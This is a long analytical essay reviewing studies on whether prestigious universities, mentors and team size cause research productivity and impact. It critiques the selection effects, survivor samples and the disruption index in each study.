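Professors at prestigious universities publish more and are cited more than professors elsewhere. Either their training or their current workplace could explain this, and the two are hard to separate because people who train at prestigious universities are also more likely to work at them. Way, Morgan and colleagues (2019) tried to separate them in *Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment*, using the same 2,453 computer science professors whose yearly output they had studied earlier. These professors came from all 205 computer science departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates.

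Way and colleagues paired professors in two ways. To test the effect of training, they paired professors who worked at similarly prestigious universities but had trained at universities of different prestige. To test the effect of the workplace, they paired professors who had similar training, publication records and citation records but took jobs of different prestige. They also matched people on age, gender, postdoctoral training and the usual publication rate in their subfield. They compared the professors in each pair over the five years after the year they started the job.

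| What differed within the pair | Number of pairs | Extra papers for the person with the more prestigious training or job | Share of pairs in which that person published more | Extra citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige of training | 359 (129 for citations) | No significant difference | 52.1% | 301 |
| Prestige of job | 194 | 5.1 | 57.4% | 344 |

More prestigious training brought more citations but no detectable increase in papers, whereas a more prestigious job brought more of both. The extra 5.1 papers amount to about one a year. But the person in the more prestigious job published more in only 57.4% of the pairs, so a few large gaps probably account for much of the average. A few large gaps probably also account for much of the average gain in citations, since the median gain from the better job was only 112.

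The contrast between training and workplace is uncertain. The shares in the table, 52.1% and 57.4%, differ by 5.3 percentage points, but with this many pairs the margin of error on that difference is about nine points. The average of 5.1 extra papers is stronger evidence that the workplace matters, but it does not establish that training matters less.

Way and colleagues also counted new citations to papers the professor had written before starting the job, so some of the 301 extra citations may have nothing to do with the professor's later research.

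### Selection, expectations and retention

A prestigious department could have more productive professors without making anyone more productive, if it hires people who already publish more or gets rid of those who publish less. It might also set high expectations that push everyone to publish. Way and colleagues tested these explanations on 555 professors who did not yet have tenure when the data were collected in 2011.

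People hired by prestigious departments had published only slightly more than other new professors before they were hired, whereas they should have published much more if selection explained the gap. For every ten places higher a department was in the prestige ranking, its new professors had written an average of 0.28 more papers in the five years before they were hired. The middle of the top fifth of departments is about 164 places above the middle of the bottom fifth, which implies a gap of 4.6 papers before hiring. In the full sample, the gap between these groups was 17 papers in the five years after hiring.

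However, people usually publish less as students than as professors, so an early gap of a few papers could reflect a difference in ability that later produces a much larger gap. A short publication record is also a noisy measure of ability, as the Q model illustrates for citations, and hiring committees have other evidence. In Undark's *What Matters Most on the Road to Scientific Success?*, Clauset acknowledged that two scientists who look identical on paper might differ in their job talks, charisma or letters of recommendation.

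Such differences would not need to be large. Suppose two graduates have the same number of papers, but one will publish four a year and the other three wherever they work. If their referees can tell who will publish more, and that graduate gets the more prestigious job, the gap after five years will be five papers even if the workplace makes no difference. Way and colleagues found a gap of about that size.

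Two other studies suggest that matching researchers on their papers misses something employers notice. *Forecasting Faculty Placement from Patterns in Co-authorship Networks* (2025) reports that a candidate's co-author network helps predict the prestige of their first job even after accounting for their output and the rank of their doctoral programme. *Do Elite Universities Overpay Their Faculty?* (Garro-Marín, Kahn and Lang, 2026) finds that elite universities do not overpay, but pay more because they hire the professors the market values most. That is evidence of selection, although the professors employers value most are not necessarily the most productive.

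To test whether departments' expectations affect output, Way and colleagues checked whether new professors' output moved towards their department's norm. After hiring, only 39.1% of them had output closer to the department's median than to their own output before hiring. This is evidence against simple conformity. But demanding departments could push all their professors to publish more without making them more alike, and the test would not detect that.

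Professors left prestigious departments about as often as they left others, and 71.9% of the 555 were still at their first university in 2017. Output was also a weak guide to who would leave. In a randomly chosen pair of one professor who stayed and one who left, the one who stayed was more productive about 62% of the time. This figure may understate the role of output, because some people leave after failing to get tenure and others leave for a better job, and combining the two groups would hide part of the relationship.

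Because these explanations looked weak, Way and colleagues concluded that prestigious departments mainly help their professors produce more. That conclusion depends on the tests of selection, which could not measure everything that committees look for.

### Graduates who never became professors

Larremore told Undark that once someone has a faculty job, "the training then doesn't matter." This is a reasonable summary of the findings on how many papers professors wrote after they were hired. But everyone in the study had become a professor, so it is weak evidence about whether the training made people better researchers. Most people with doctorates don't become professors. *An analysis of doctoral prestige and faculty composition in Canadian mechanical engineering* reports that, as of 2015, only 15% of US doctoral graduates got a faculty post within three years.

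Like other survivor samples, this group of professors could completely hide a benefit of training. Suppose departments hire only people who can write four papers a year. A famous programme and a lesser-known one each admit 100 equally able students. The famous programme trains them better, so 30 of its graduates reach the standard, compared with 10 from the other. All 40 become professors and write four papers a year. A comparison of those 40 would show no difference in output between the programmes, even though the better training had tripled a student's chance of becoming a productive professor.

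The same problem arises if the students differ from the start. Graduates of less prestigious programmes who win jobs at top universities are unusual and may be stronger than their colleagues in ways the data do not record. Clauset's article describes Jim Herbsleb, who earned his doctorate at the University of Nebraska, ranked 128th, and became a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon, ranked seventh. He cold-called a researcher at the University of Michigan and offered to work for free until a postdoctoral position became available. If Herbsleb publishes as much as a colleague from a top-ranked programme, that does not show the two programmes were equally good, because few Nebraska graduates would have done what he did.

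The comparison among all psychology students is consistent with this. Students at the top ten universities had an average publication score about twice that of students elsewhere. Among computer scientists who became professors, by contrast, Way and colleagues found no significant relationship between the prestige of their training and how much they had published before they were hired. The fields differ, but this pattern would be expected if hiring standards exclude most of the less productive graduates of every programme.

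The equal output of the hired professors is also some evidence against strong favouritism towards famous degrees, at least if the committees were trying to predict how much candidates would publish. If committees had been accepting much weaker candidates from famous universities, those hires should have published less than their colleagues, and they did not. This is not conclusive, because weak candidates who only just got in could be hidden among many excellent ones from the same universities.

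If two professors already hold similar jobs, knowing where they earned their doctorates therefore does little to predict their future output. This may not hold when choosing among new graduates, because nobody has yet screened them for that job.

Where researchers trained may also affect whether they stay in academia. Wapman and colleagues found that professors who trained at universities that produce few faculty were nearly twice as likely to leave academia in a given year as those who trained at the universities that produce most faculty. The first group may have been less well prepared, but they may also have had worse jobs, with less money and fewer students.

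### More students and postdocs

If prestigious departments do make people more productive, the most likely reason is that they provide more people to work with. *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities* (Zhang, Wapman and colleagues, 2022) studied 78,802 professors in 25 disciplines at 262 US universities. Professors at the most prestigious universities published about twice as many papers a year as those at the least prestigious.

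Zhang and colleagues divided each professor's papers into those written with members of the professor's research group and the rest. They had no lists of group members, so they counted as a member any co-author who shared the professor's address and was not a professor. They compared 12 disciplines in which professors usually publish with their groups to 13 in which they usually do not.

Professors in the first set published an average of 1.92 papers a year, and those in the second published 1.05. The whole difference came from papers with group members. Without those papers, the averages were 0.74 and 0.78.

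Larger groups could also explain much of the advantage of prestigious universities. In disciplines where groups publish together, the most prestigious tenth of universities had 4.2 times as many funded graduate students and postdocs per professor as the least prestigious tenth. But individual group members published hardly any more at prestigious universities than elsewhere. Professors who had the same number of group members over their careers had also written about the same number of papers with them, whether their university was in the more or the less prestigious half.

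The published figures suggest that group size explains most, but not all, of the rise in productivity with prestige. With each step up from one tenth of the prestige ranking to the next, professors wrote 0.06 more papers a year with group members and 0.04 more without them. Group papers therefore account for about 60% of the increase. Zhang and colleagues call the rise in other papers modest and do not explain it. Some of those papers may have involved students or postdocs whom the address rule missed, which would make the true share of group papers higher.

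To test whether the workplace causes research groups to grow, Zhang and colleagues followed 778 professors who changed universities in mid-career. They matched the professors on discipline, rank, earlier output, earlier group size and other factors. Three to four years after the move, those who went to places with more funded students and postdocs had on average 0.9 more group members than those who went to places with fewer.

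This is better evidence than a comparison of universities, because it follows the same people as they change workplaces. But the professors were not assigned to universities at random. A richer department may recruit someone whose research is about to become more successful and who would have built a larger group anywhere. The test also measured group size, not the number of papers, so the effect on output depends on the separate finding that larger groups publish more.

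Grants also complicate the explanation, because professors who are good at winning them can pay for more students, and a department full of such professors will have a lot of funded labour. Zhang and colleagues had no data on when professors received funding. They conclude that greater skill or insight does not explain the greater output of elite professors. However, a skill that helps people win grants and attract students could produce much the same pattern.

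In computer science, the labour advantage is smaller. The most prestigious tenth, which contains about a tenth of the professors, had 13.2% of the funded students and postdocs, compared with 31.6% in biology. This was the lowest share in any discipline where groups publish together. Computer scientists at top departments therefore had only about a third more funded researchers each than the average for their field, which may not be enough to explain the gap Way and colleagues found. In their analysis of computer science departments, professors published more where there were more doctoral students per professor, but the extra papers were not necessarily better cited.

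Clauset suggested to Undark that students might matter too, and that some professors may owe their success to working with great ones. Neither study measured how good the students were. Zhang and colleagues found that group members publish about the same number of papers at every university, which is evidence against students having a large effect on the number of papers, but students at top universities could still write papers with more impact.

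The benefits of a prestigious workplace also seem to depend on the field and the period. Kim, Morse and Zingales (2007), in *Are Elite Universities Losing Their Competitive Edge?*, found that working at a top 25 university raised the output of economics and finance professors in the 1970s. The effect weakened in the 1980s and had disappeared by the 1990s, which they attribute to physical closeness to productive colleagues becoming less important. Economists have traditionally relied less on large groups of funded students than laboratory scientists do, so they may have lost less by working elsewhere once remote collaboration became easy.

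The main lesson for judging researchers is that their output depends partly on their job. A professor with three students who publishes four papers a year may be doing as well as one with nine students who publishes ten. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the gap would mostly close if the first professor got the funding to hire six more students. The study counted papers but did not assess their impact, so it doesn't show whether the additional papers would be any good.

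### Where the most prominent researchers started

Another way to study the value of a prestigious university is to look at where famous researchers started their careers. For *Early-career factors largely determine the future impact of prominent researchers*, Alexander Krauss, Lluís Danús and Marta Sales-Pardo took the 100 researchers with the highest h-index in each of eight fields and checked whether they had worked at one of the world's top 25 universities within five years of their first publication.

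| Field | Share at a top 25 university early on |
|---|---|
| Development economics | 71% |
| Cognitive psychology | 67% |
| Genetics | 56% |
| Philosophy of science | 45% |
| Social inequalities in public health | 38% |
| Metabolomics | 37% |
| Network science | 34% |
| Network ecology | 28% |
| All eight fields | 47% |

Krauss and colleagues conclude that being at a top university is an important driver of success in traditional fields and a less important one in younger fields, such as network science and network ecology. But the table gives only the share of successful people who had been at a top university. A young researcher would want to know the share of people at top universities who became successful, which also depends on how many people started there and did not succeed.

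The share of prominent researchers who started at top universities doesn't show how much likelier people there were to become prominent, unless we also know how many people started there. Suppose 10,000 people enter a field and 100 become prominent, 47 of whom started at top universities. If 1,000 of the 10,000 started at top universities, 4.7% of them became prominent, eight times the 0.6% rate for everyone else. If 4,000 started there, 1.2% of them became prominent, compared with 0.9% of the others.

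The comparison between fields has the same problem. If 40% of young development economists but only 5% of young network ecologists worked at top universities, those at top universities would be about 3.7 times as likely as those elsewhere to become prominent in development economics, and 7.4 times as likely in network ecology. A top university would then matter more in network ecology, the younger field. The 40% and 5% are made up, but the study has no actual figures that would rule them out.

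Krauss and colleagues compare the 47% with their estimate that only 0.6% of the world's researchers work at the top 25 universities. However, they got the 0.6% by dividing those universities' staff by all researchers, including those in companies and government. Dividing by the number of university researchers, which they use elsewhere in the paper, gives 3%. Even the 3% is a poor comparison, because it covers researchers of all ages and fields worldwide, whereas the prominent researchers were at the start of their careers in eight fields, and nearly all were in Europe or North America.

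The university ranking also dates from 2021, long after many of these careers began. Universities can rise in the rankings partly because people who worked there became famous, so the ranking may reflect some of the success it is supposed to predict.

Among the prominent researchers, those who had been at a top university were about as likely as the rest to have the other early advantages in the study. For example, 79% of them had published in one of their field's five leading journals, compared with 76% of the rest. When Krauss and colleagues used early-career features to predict which of these researchers would rank highest, a top university was a weaker predictor than a paper in a leading journal or work with another prominent researcher. A top university may still help researchers become prominent, but this comparison can't test that because everyone in the sample already was.

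The paper is also inconsistent about its main result. In the abstract, over 95% of prominent researchers "across multiple fields" had at least one of four early advantages: a top 25 university, a paper in a leading journal, a majority of papers in the top quarter of journals, or a prominent co-author. In the body, the share is 92% across all eight fields and reaches 95% in only four of them. Neither figure can be used to predict who will become prominent, because a single paper in a leading journal counts as an advantage, and far more people publish one than can ever be among the top 100 in their field.

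## Mentors and early co-authors

Students often choose a university because they want to work with a particular professor, and many eminent scientists trained under other eminent scientists. A mentor could contribute to a student's success in several ways:

- teaching skills that are hard to learn from books, such as how to choose a problem
- lending a reputation that makes editors, employers and prize committees take the student more seriously
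- giving access to money, equipment, collaborators and promising projects
- attracting and choosing better students, who would have done just as well elsewhere

Mentors make no difference if selection explains the whole pattern. If the mentors' reputation explains it, their students succeed partly at the expense of equally good researchers with unknown mentors.

### Mathematicians and their students

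Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010), in *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, studied 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960. They measured success by the number of doctoral students each later trained. The measure is unusual, but mathematicians with more students also tended to publish more.

To estimate how many students each mathematician would have trained if mentors made no difference, they built 1,000 random versions of the family tree. These kept everyone's graduation date and number of students but shuffled who had trained whom. Compared with the random trees:

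- students of mentors who trained fewer than three people had 37% more students than expected
- students whom prolific mentors (those with ten or more students) trained in the first third of their careers had 29% more than expected
- students whom prolific mentors trained in the last third of their careers had 31% fewer than expected

The contrast between a prolific mentor's early and late students is the most informative result. The mentors are the same people, so their lasting talent can't explain the difference. Mentors may spend less time on each student as their groups grow, but ambitious students may also prefer mentors whose careers are still rising. Malmgren and colleagues suggest both explanations but cannot separate them.

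The 37% may partly reflect the source of the data, the Mathematics Genealogy Project, which relies on contributors. If contributors are more likely to trace the adviser of a prolific mathematician, an obscure adviser with one student will tend to appear only when that student did well.

*A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) later applied the same measure to over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Those with several supervisors did better than those with one. Scientists whose supervisors had different expertise were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none.

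Postdoctoral mentors may matter more than doctoral supervisors. *Exploring the identity development of the budding neuroscientist at postgraduate level* reports that Liénard and colleagues concluded this in 2018 from data on almost 19,000 researchers. But postdoctoral mentors can see more of an applicant's record than doctoral supervisors can, so the result could also come from their choosing stronger applicants.

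### Students of future prizewinners

In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried to compare equally good students, using data on 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. They matched mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who did not, on 11 characteristics, including field, citations, number of students and university rank. The matched mentors had similar records up to the year of the prize.

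Ma and colleagues counted only those students of prizewinners who graduated before the prize. If students choose mentors by their visible records, the future prizewinners and the other mentors should have attracted similar students. The two groups of mentors would then differ only in a skill that applicants could not yet see, the ability to do and communicate prizewinning research.

These students were 5.2 times as likely as the other mentors' students to win a prize, and 4.4 times as likely to enter the US National Academy of Sciences. The ratios were similar for students who graduated at least ten years before their mentor's prize. In a regression with many control variables, the odds ratios fell to 2.1 for prizes and 1.4 for the academy.

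Some evidence suggests that the students started out equal. About 5% of each group got a first job in the top category of universities. For roughly the first ten years, the future prizewinners' students had fewer citations than the others, 28 a year compared with 37, and then overtook them. This counts against the idea that future prizewinners simply took the students who looked strongest.

But the early gap shows that the two groups were not identical. The future prizewinners may have attracted students who preferred slow, ambitious projects. Well-informed students may also have known which mentors were doing exceptional work long before a prize committee did. Ma and colleagues found no difference in IQ among a sample of students with data from Mensa, but Mensa admits only people who score in the top 2%. If the students were members, their scores would fall in too narrow a range to show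 most differences.

The design does not rule out the mentor's reputation as an explanation either. The students graduated before their mentor won the prize, but many of them would have become candidates for prizes afterward, when the mentor's support carried more weight. The regression controls for the students' own citation impact, and those with a future prizewinner as mentor still had twice the odds of winning a prize. Either their work was better than other work with similar citations, or prize committees were more likely to notice it.

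According to the paper's abstract, its models explain 34% to 44% of the variance in students' success. Adding the mentor's future prize raised that figure by only about one percentage point in each model. Most of the explained variance comes from other variables, such as the students' own citations.

### Leaving the mentor's topic

Ma and colleagues also found that the most successful students worked on topics their mentors had not studied and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors. According to their regression table, a student's odds of winning a prize were 24% lower for each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of papers written with the mentor, though their text gives an effect about half as large. They suggest that good mentors pass on skills that students can apply to new subjects.

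However, success could cause the independence. Suppose two students each write five papers with their mentor. One then leaves research, so the mentor is a co-author on all of her papers. The other stays and writes 45 more without the mentor, who is then a co-author on only 10% of her papers. The second student is more likely to win a prize, but mainly because she is still doing research. A fairer test would measure independence at a fixed point, such as five years after graduation, and count only later success.

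Mentees may also find it hard to outdo a mentor in the mentor's own topics. *The independence paradox in scientific careers* (2024) reports that only 1% of mentees had more impact than their mentors in primary topics but less in secondary ones. This does not show that switching topics helps, because an established mentor has usually had many more years to accumulate citations in a field.

### Early papers with top scientists

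A single early paper with a well-known scientist also predicts later success. *Early coauthorship with top scientists predicts success in academic careers* (Li, Aste and colleagues, 2019) followed 22,601 researchers with careers of at least 20 years. It checked whether each had written a paper in their first three years with a top scientist, defined as one of the most cited 5% in a discipline.

They then paired researchers who had a top co-author with researchers who didn't but had similar early output, early citations and institutional prestige. Everyone in these pairs had at most ten citations after three years. The table counts citations up to year 20, excluding citations to papers from the first three years.

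| Field | Pairs | Citations with an early top co-author | Citations without one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell biology | 468 | 316 | 247 | 28% |
| Chemistry | 1,443 | 260 | 210 | 24% |
| Neuroscience | 1,602 | 315 | 273 | 15% |
| Physics | 1,362 | 343 | 249 | 38% |

The association was strongest for researchers with unremarkable early records. Among researchers outside the top tenth for output, citations and institutional prestige, 27.2% of those with an early top co-author were top scientists in year 20, compared with 15.7% of those without one. Among researchers in the top tenth on all three, a top co-author made no difference.

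Li, Aste and colleagues controlled for early records in a regression and found odds ratios of only 1.14 to 1.19. Taken at face value, an effect of that size would raise the average researcher's chance of becoming a top scientist from 25% to 27% or 28%.

They acknowledge that top scientists may attract the best students, but argue that the results are systematic enough to make a real benefit more plausible. This is unconvincing because selection would also produce systematic results. Selection could even explain why the association is strongest for people with ordinary records. A top scientist who has worked with a student knows things about them that three years of papers do not reveal, and this knowledge matters less when the student's record is already outstanding.

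Sekara, Deville and colleagues (2018), in *The chaperone effect in scientific publishing*, found that scientists seldom appear as the senior author in a top multidisciplinary journal unless they have already published there. The effect is stronger in medicine and biology than in other natural sciences. This may be because junior authors learn from an experienced colleague what the journal's editors want, or because editors trust names they recognise.

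Differences between scientists could produce much the same pattern. Suppose a tenth of scientists have a 10% chance of getting any given paper into a particular journal, everyone else has a 0.5% chance, and nobody learns anything by publishing there. Among scientists who each wrote ten papers as junior authors, those who got at least one into the journal would be seven times as likely as the rest to get their first paper as senior author into it.

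Access to a mentor's projects is sometimes enough to produce a measured outcome such as a patent. Delgado and Murray found in *Faculty as catalysts for training new inventors* that 4% of science and engineering doctoral students at 25 leading US universities filed a first patent during their training, compared with 23% of those with prolific inventors as advisers. The advisers shared patents with their students, so a student could become an inventor by joining a project that was already on course for a patent.

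### Dividing the credit

How often a researcher's early papers are cited depends heavily on the senior author. *The golden cage of science* (Zhang, Bi and Zhou, 2026) examined 5.3 million articles from 1990 to 2010. The median article had about 10 citations when its first and last authors had similar h-indices, and about 38 when the last author's was far higher. But articles with a large gap were less disruptive. Eminent professors may steer juniors towards established lines of research, or they may lead projects that need juniors to extend existing work.

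In *Untangling the network effects of productivity and prominence among scientists*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to separate each researcher's contribution from those of their co-authors. In their model, each person has a number θ, and the chance that a paper by researchers i and j becomes highly cited is θᵢ + θⱼ. They estimated each person's θ from the papers that person wrote with different partners. The average θ among 198,202 mid-career researchers was 0.04, so two average researchers would expect 8% of their joint papers to be highly cited.

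Of the researchers who worked with a high-θ senior co-author in their first five years, 39.8% were among the most cited 5% in their field by year 15, compared with 16.3% of the others. These are ordinary citation counts, so they include citations to papers written with the senior co-author. Li, Zhang and colleagues do not claim the collaboration caused the difference.

They also found that researchers at non-elite institutions received 39.9% fewer citations than those at elite ones, but only 19.9% fewer after matching on the number and type of co-authors. The co-authors available at a prestigious workplace may therefore raise a researcher's citations as well as output, although successful researchers also find it easier to attract good co-authors.

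Collaboration after the early years is also linked to success, but it is unclear which causes which. *Academic collaborations and movements towards successful careers in physics* (She, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) grouped 35,708 physicists by how their collaborations changed between years 5 and 15 of their careers. One group had the most papers, the most citations per paper and the highest chance of becoming group leaders. Its members started with co-authors who seldom worked with one another. They then gained new co-authors unusually fast, and their co-authors increasingly published together.

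Becoming a group leader would change a physicist's collaborations in this way, because new leaders hire students and postdocs, who publish with the leader and with each other. The change may therefore result from success, and young physicists who imitated it might gain nothing.

### Professors dismissed in Nazi Germany

In 1933 the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish and "politically unreliable" civil servants, including university professors. Within two years, German universities had lost 18.3% of their mathematics professors, whose papers accounted for almost half of the profession's citations. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17, while Munich and Hamburg lost none.

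In *Quality Matters*, Waldinger (2010) used the dismissals as a natural experiment. He studied 690 people who completed mathematics doctorates in Germany between 1923 and 1938, and compared how students' outcomes changed in departments that lost professors and in those that did not. Comparing changes removes the effect of lasting differences between departments, such as Göttingen's ability to attract the best students. He measured a department's quality by the average citations to its professors' earlier papers.

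| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in faculty quality |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24.1% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 18.7% | +10 percentage points |
| Received any citations in their lifetime | 29.9% | +16 percentage points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These effects are large, and selection cannot easily explain them, because the government did not consider students' ability when it chose which professors to dismiss. Some selection may remain. German students often changed universities, so strong ones could have left the damaged departments after 1933. The data also leave out students who never finished.

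Losing a supervisor halfway through a dissertation could also harm a student through disruption, regardless of the supervisor's quality. But some departments lost professors who were weaker than their colleagues, so average quality there rose. This helps separate the effect of quality from that of disruption.

The results are strong evidence that the setting matters, but they do not separate the effect of teaching from the effects of reputation and contacts, because the students lost all three at once. Times Higher Education reports that the students who suffered most had worked under highly cited professors, which suggests that the supervisor mattered as well as the department.

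Way and colleagues, by contrast, found no detectable effect of prestigious training on the output of computer scientists, but they studied only those who had become professors. Waldinger followed everyone who finished a doctorate, fewer than one in five of whom became full professors, so his data could also reflect an advantage in entering the profession.

*Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, found that the output of professors who stayed depended on the quality of their co-authors but not on the quality of their department. Established researchers can get help from colleagues elsewhere, whereas students depend much more on the people around them.

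### Co-authors of scientists who died

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2010) studied the collaborators of 112 eminent scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. The collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% on average and did not recover. Their own ability did not change when the star died, so selection cannot explain the fall.

The decline was sharper for collaborators whose research overlapped more with the star's, according to UC San Diego's description of an earlier version of the study, which covered 8,220 collaborators. Physical and social closeness mattered less. This suggests that the collaborators lost a source of ideas more than a useful contact.

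The 5% to 8% figure does not measure how much a famous mentor helps a student. Many collaborators were already established, and a student who had learned how to choose problems would keep that skill after the mentor's death. If teaching is a mentor's main benefit, this method would miss most of it.

A star's collaborators may also benefit from a lack of competition. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that after a star's death, collaborators published less in the star's field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Outsiders seem reluctant to challenge a living leader, so working with a star may help a researcher more than it helps the field.

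### Judging a candidate with a famous mentor

A famous mentor is probably evidence about both the student and the setting. Waldinger's results make it hard to believe that selection explains everything, but the size of the selection effect is unknown because none of these studies assigned students to mentors at random.

An employer does not need to know whether a mentor chose a talented student or taught them well, because a candidate brings both talent and learned skills to a new job. The harder problem is discounting the advantages the candidate will leave behind, such as the mentor's ideas, funding and name on the papers.

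Li, Zhang and colleagues' model can illustrate the discount. Suppose Mei and Tom have each written ten papers with their mentors, two of them highly cited. Mei's mentor has a θ of 0.16, and Tom's has the average θ of 0.04. An average student writing ten papers would have, on average, two highly cited ones with Mei's mentor and 0.8 with Tom's. Tom's record is therefore slightly better evidence of his own contribution than Mei's is of hers. The difference is small because an average student with Tom's mentor would still have at least two highly cited papers about 19% of the time.

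Mei might still be the better candidate if her mentor chose her from many applicants after seeing her work. If the mentor takes almost anyone who brings their own funding, the mentor's fame is much weaker evidence about her. Papers that either candidate wrote without their mentor would be more informative than the mentor's reputation.

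## Working alone, in small teams and in large teams

Most scientists publish nearly everything with other people, starting with their mentors. This raises two questions: whether individuals, small teams or large teams produce the most influential research, and how much credit one member deserves for a team's work. These questions are separate because large teams could write the best papers even if most of their members contributed little.

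### Citations to solo and team papers

Research has become more collaborative in almost every field. In science and engineering, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 in 1955 to 3.5 in 2000. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19% to 57%.

Team papers also receive more citations than solo papers, and their lead has grown. In science and engineering, they received 1.7 times as many in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. In the 1950s, a solo author was still more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers. By 2000, a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to receive at least 1,000 citations. Teams have more people to cite their own work, but excluding self-citations lowered the ratios by only 5% to 10%.

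Solo papers are also more likely to have no citations. In the data from *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (Huang and Xie, 2026), 39% of solo papers had none, compared with 25% of papers by two authors and 14.5% of papers by ten or more. Some of the uncited solo papers are probably editorials or comments.

These figures compare citations per paper and don't account for the time people spent on each one. In the 1990s, two-author papers in science and engineering received 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers, or 0.87 times as many per author. If two researchers each spent as long on a joint paper as on a solo one, they would get slightly more citations in total by working separately, but if the joint paper took each of them half as long, they would get many more by working together. Citation databases don't record hours, so we can't tell from them which case is more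 common. Team papers may also be cited more because teams work on more popular subjects, or because good researchers find it easier to attract collaborators.

### The disruption index

Citation counts do not reveal whether a paper replaced older work or extended it. The disruption index tries to measure this by sorting later papers into three groups:

- nᵢ papers cite the new paper but none of its references
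- nⱼ papers cite both the new paper and at least one of its references
- nₖ papers cite at least one of the references but not the new paper

The index is then:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Suppose five later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its references, and three cite only the references. Then D is (5 − 2)/10, or 0.3. D would be 1 if all ten cited only the new paper, and −1 if all ten cited it along with its references. Researchers call papers with a positive score disruptive and those with a negative score developmental.

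In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) calculated D for more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. To test the measure, they asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developmental papers in their fields. The papers named as disruptive had an average D of 0.215, and those named as developmental had an average of −0.011.

In all three kinds of work, D fell as teams grew. Among papers with at least one citation, 8.6% of those by a single author were in the most disruptive 5%, compared with 1.4% of those by ten authors. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be in the most cited 5%. Small teams tended to build on older, less popular work and waited longer for recognition, while large teams built on recent successes and were cited quickly.

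Leaving out uncited papers makes solo work look somewhat better than it is. If the uncited shares in Huang and Xie's data also applied here, about 5.2% of all solo papers and 1.2% of all ten-author papers would be highly disruptive. The gap would then be a little over fourfold instead of sixfold.

Differences between the people who choose small and large teams explain only part of the pattern. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, reports that nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when the same scientists' papers were compared with one another, allowing for topic. Even so, the project may determine the size of the team. A scientist with a strange idea may find few people willing to join, whereas an established line of research can attract dozens, and removing some of them would not make the work more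 original.

The earlier version also reports that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged grants from major government agencies, those by small teams were no more disruptive than those by large teams. This may be because reviewers prefer conservative proposals, or because researchers feel bound to do what they proposed.

Engineering and computer science were the only consistent exceptions to the link between small teams and disruption. Wu and colleagues had data only on journal articles, which leave out much of the research in these fields, so it is unclear whether the link holds there.

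### The dispute over reference lists

Much of the criticism of D concerns its dependence on the length of a paper's reference list. Suppose the new paper in the example had also cited a standard methods paper. One of the five later papers that cite the new paper but none of its original references also cites the methods paper, as do 40 otherwise unrelated papers. D falls from 0.3 to (4 − 3)/50, or 0.02, although the research is the same.

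*The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) tested this using a change at *PNAS*, which began publishing some articles in a longer, online-only format in 2011. These articles had 39% more references than the others but similar team sizes and citations. Their disruption scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

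Petersen and colleagues then analysed 7.8 million articles, controlling for references and citations. The gap in disruption between teams of two and teams of 25 was only 0.09 standard deviations, and over most of the range larger teams were slightly more disruptive. They argue that Wu and colleagues made the effect look large by reporting percentiles. Most papers have a D close to zero, so a tiny change in D can move a paper by many percentiles. This criticism is fair for averages, but team sizes that differ little on average can still differ a lot in their share of extreme papers, which matters more to someone looking for breakthroughs.

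In reply, Lin, Li and Wu (2025) pointed out in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that Petersen and colleagues had counted citations for only five years. They repeated the analysis with the same controls and found that larger teams looked more disruptive after five years but less disruptive after ten or more. They found the same reversal when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and again after twenty. If they are right, the disruption index is of little use for judging recent work, because the comparison between small and large teams can reverse in later years.

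Huang and Xie's results suggest that the time allowed for citations is not the whole explanation. In their data, larger teams had lower scores whether citations were counted for two years or for thirty. They attribute this to larger teams' longer reference lists. When they scrambled which papers cited which but kept the number of references almost unchanged, about 85% of the fall in D with longer lists remained. When they randomly deleted references from team papers until the lists were as short as those of solo papers, larger teams were more disruptive over every period.

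Deleting references at random may have overcorrected. Suppose a team paper has 40 references, and nearly everyone who cites it also cites one famous predecessor on the list. Keeping 20 references at random removes the predecessor half the time, and the paper then looks disruptive. A solo author who listed only 20 references would probably have included that predecessor.

Reference lists also don't simply get longer as teams grow. In Huang and Xie's data, papers from the 2000s had an average of 32.9 references if they had one author, 27.9 if they had four, and 34.8 if they had ten or more. Average length therefore can't explain why solo papers score higher than papers by four people. Very short lists might explain it, because D is highest for papers with such lists and solo papers have them more often.

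Huang and Xie also propose a new measure, which calculates D against one reference at a time and averages the results. The new measure rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers by ten or more authors, and it is also better at identifying famous work. A randomly chosen Nobel prizewinning paper outscores a randomly chosen ordinary paper 98% of the time on the new measure and 73% of the time on the old one. For *Science* magazine's breakthroughs of the year, the figures are 95% and 26%.

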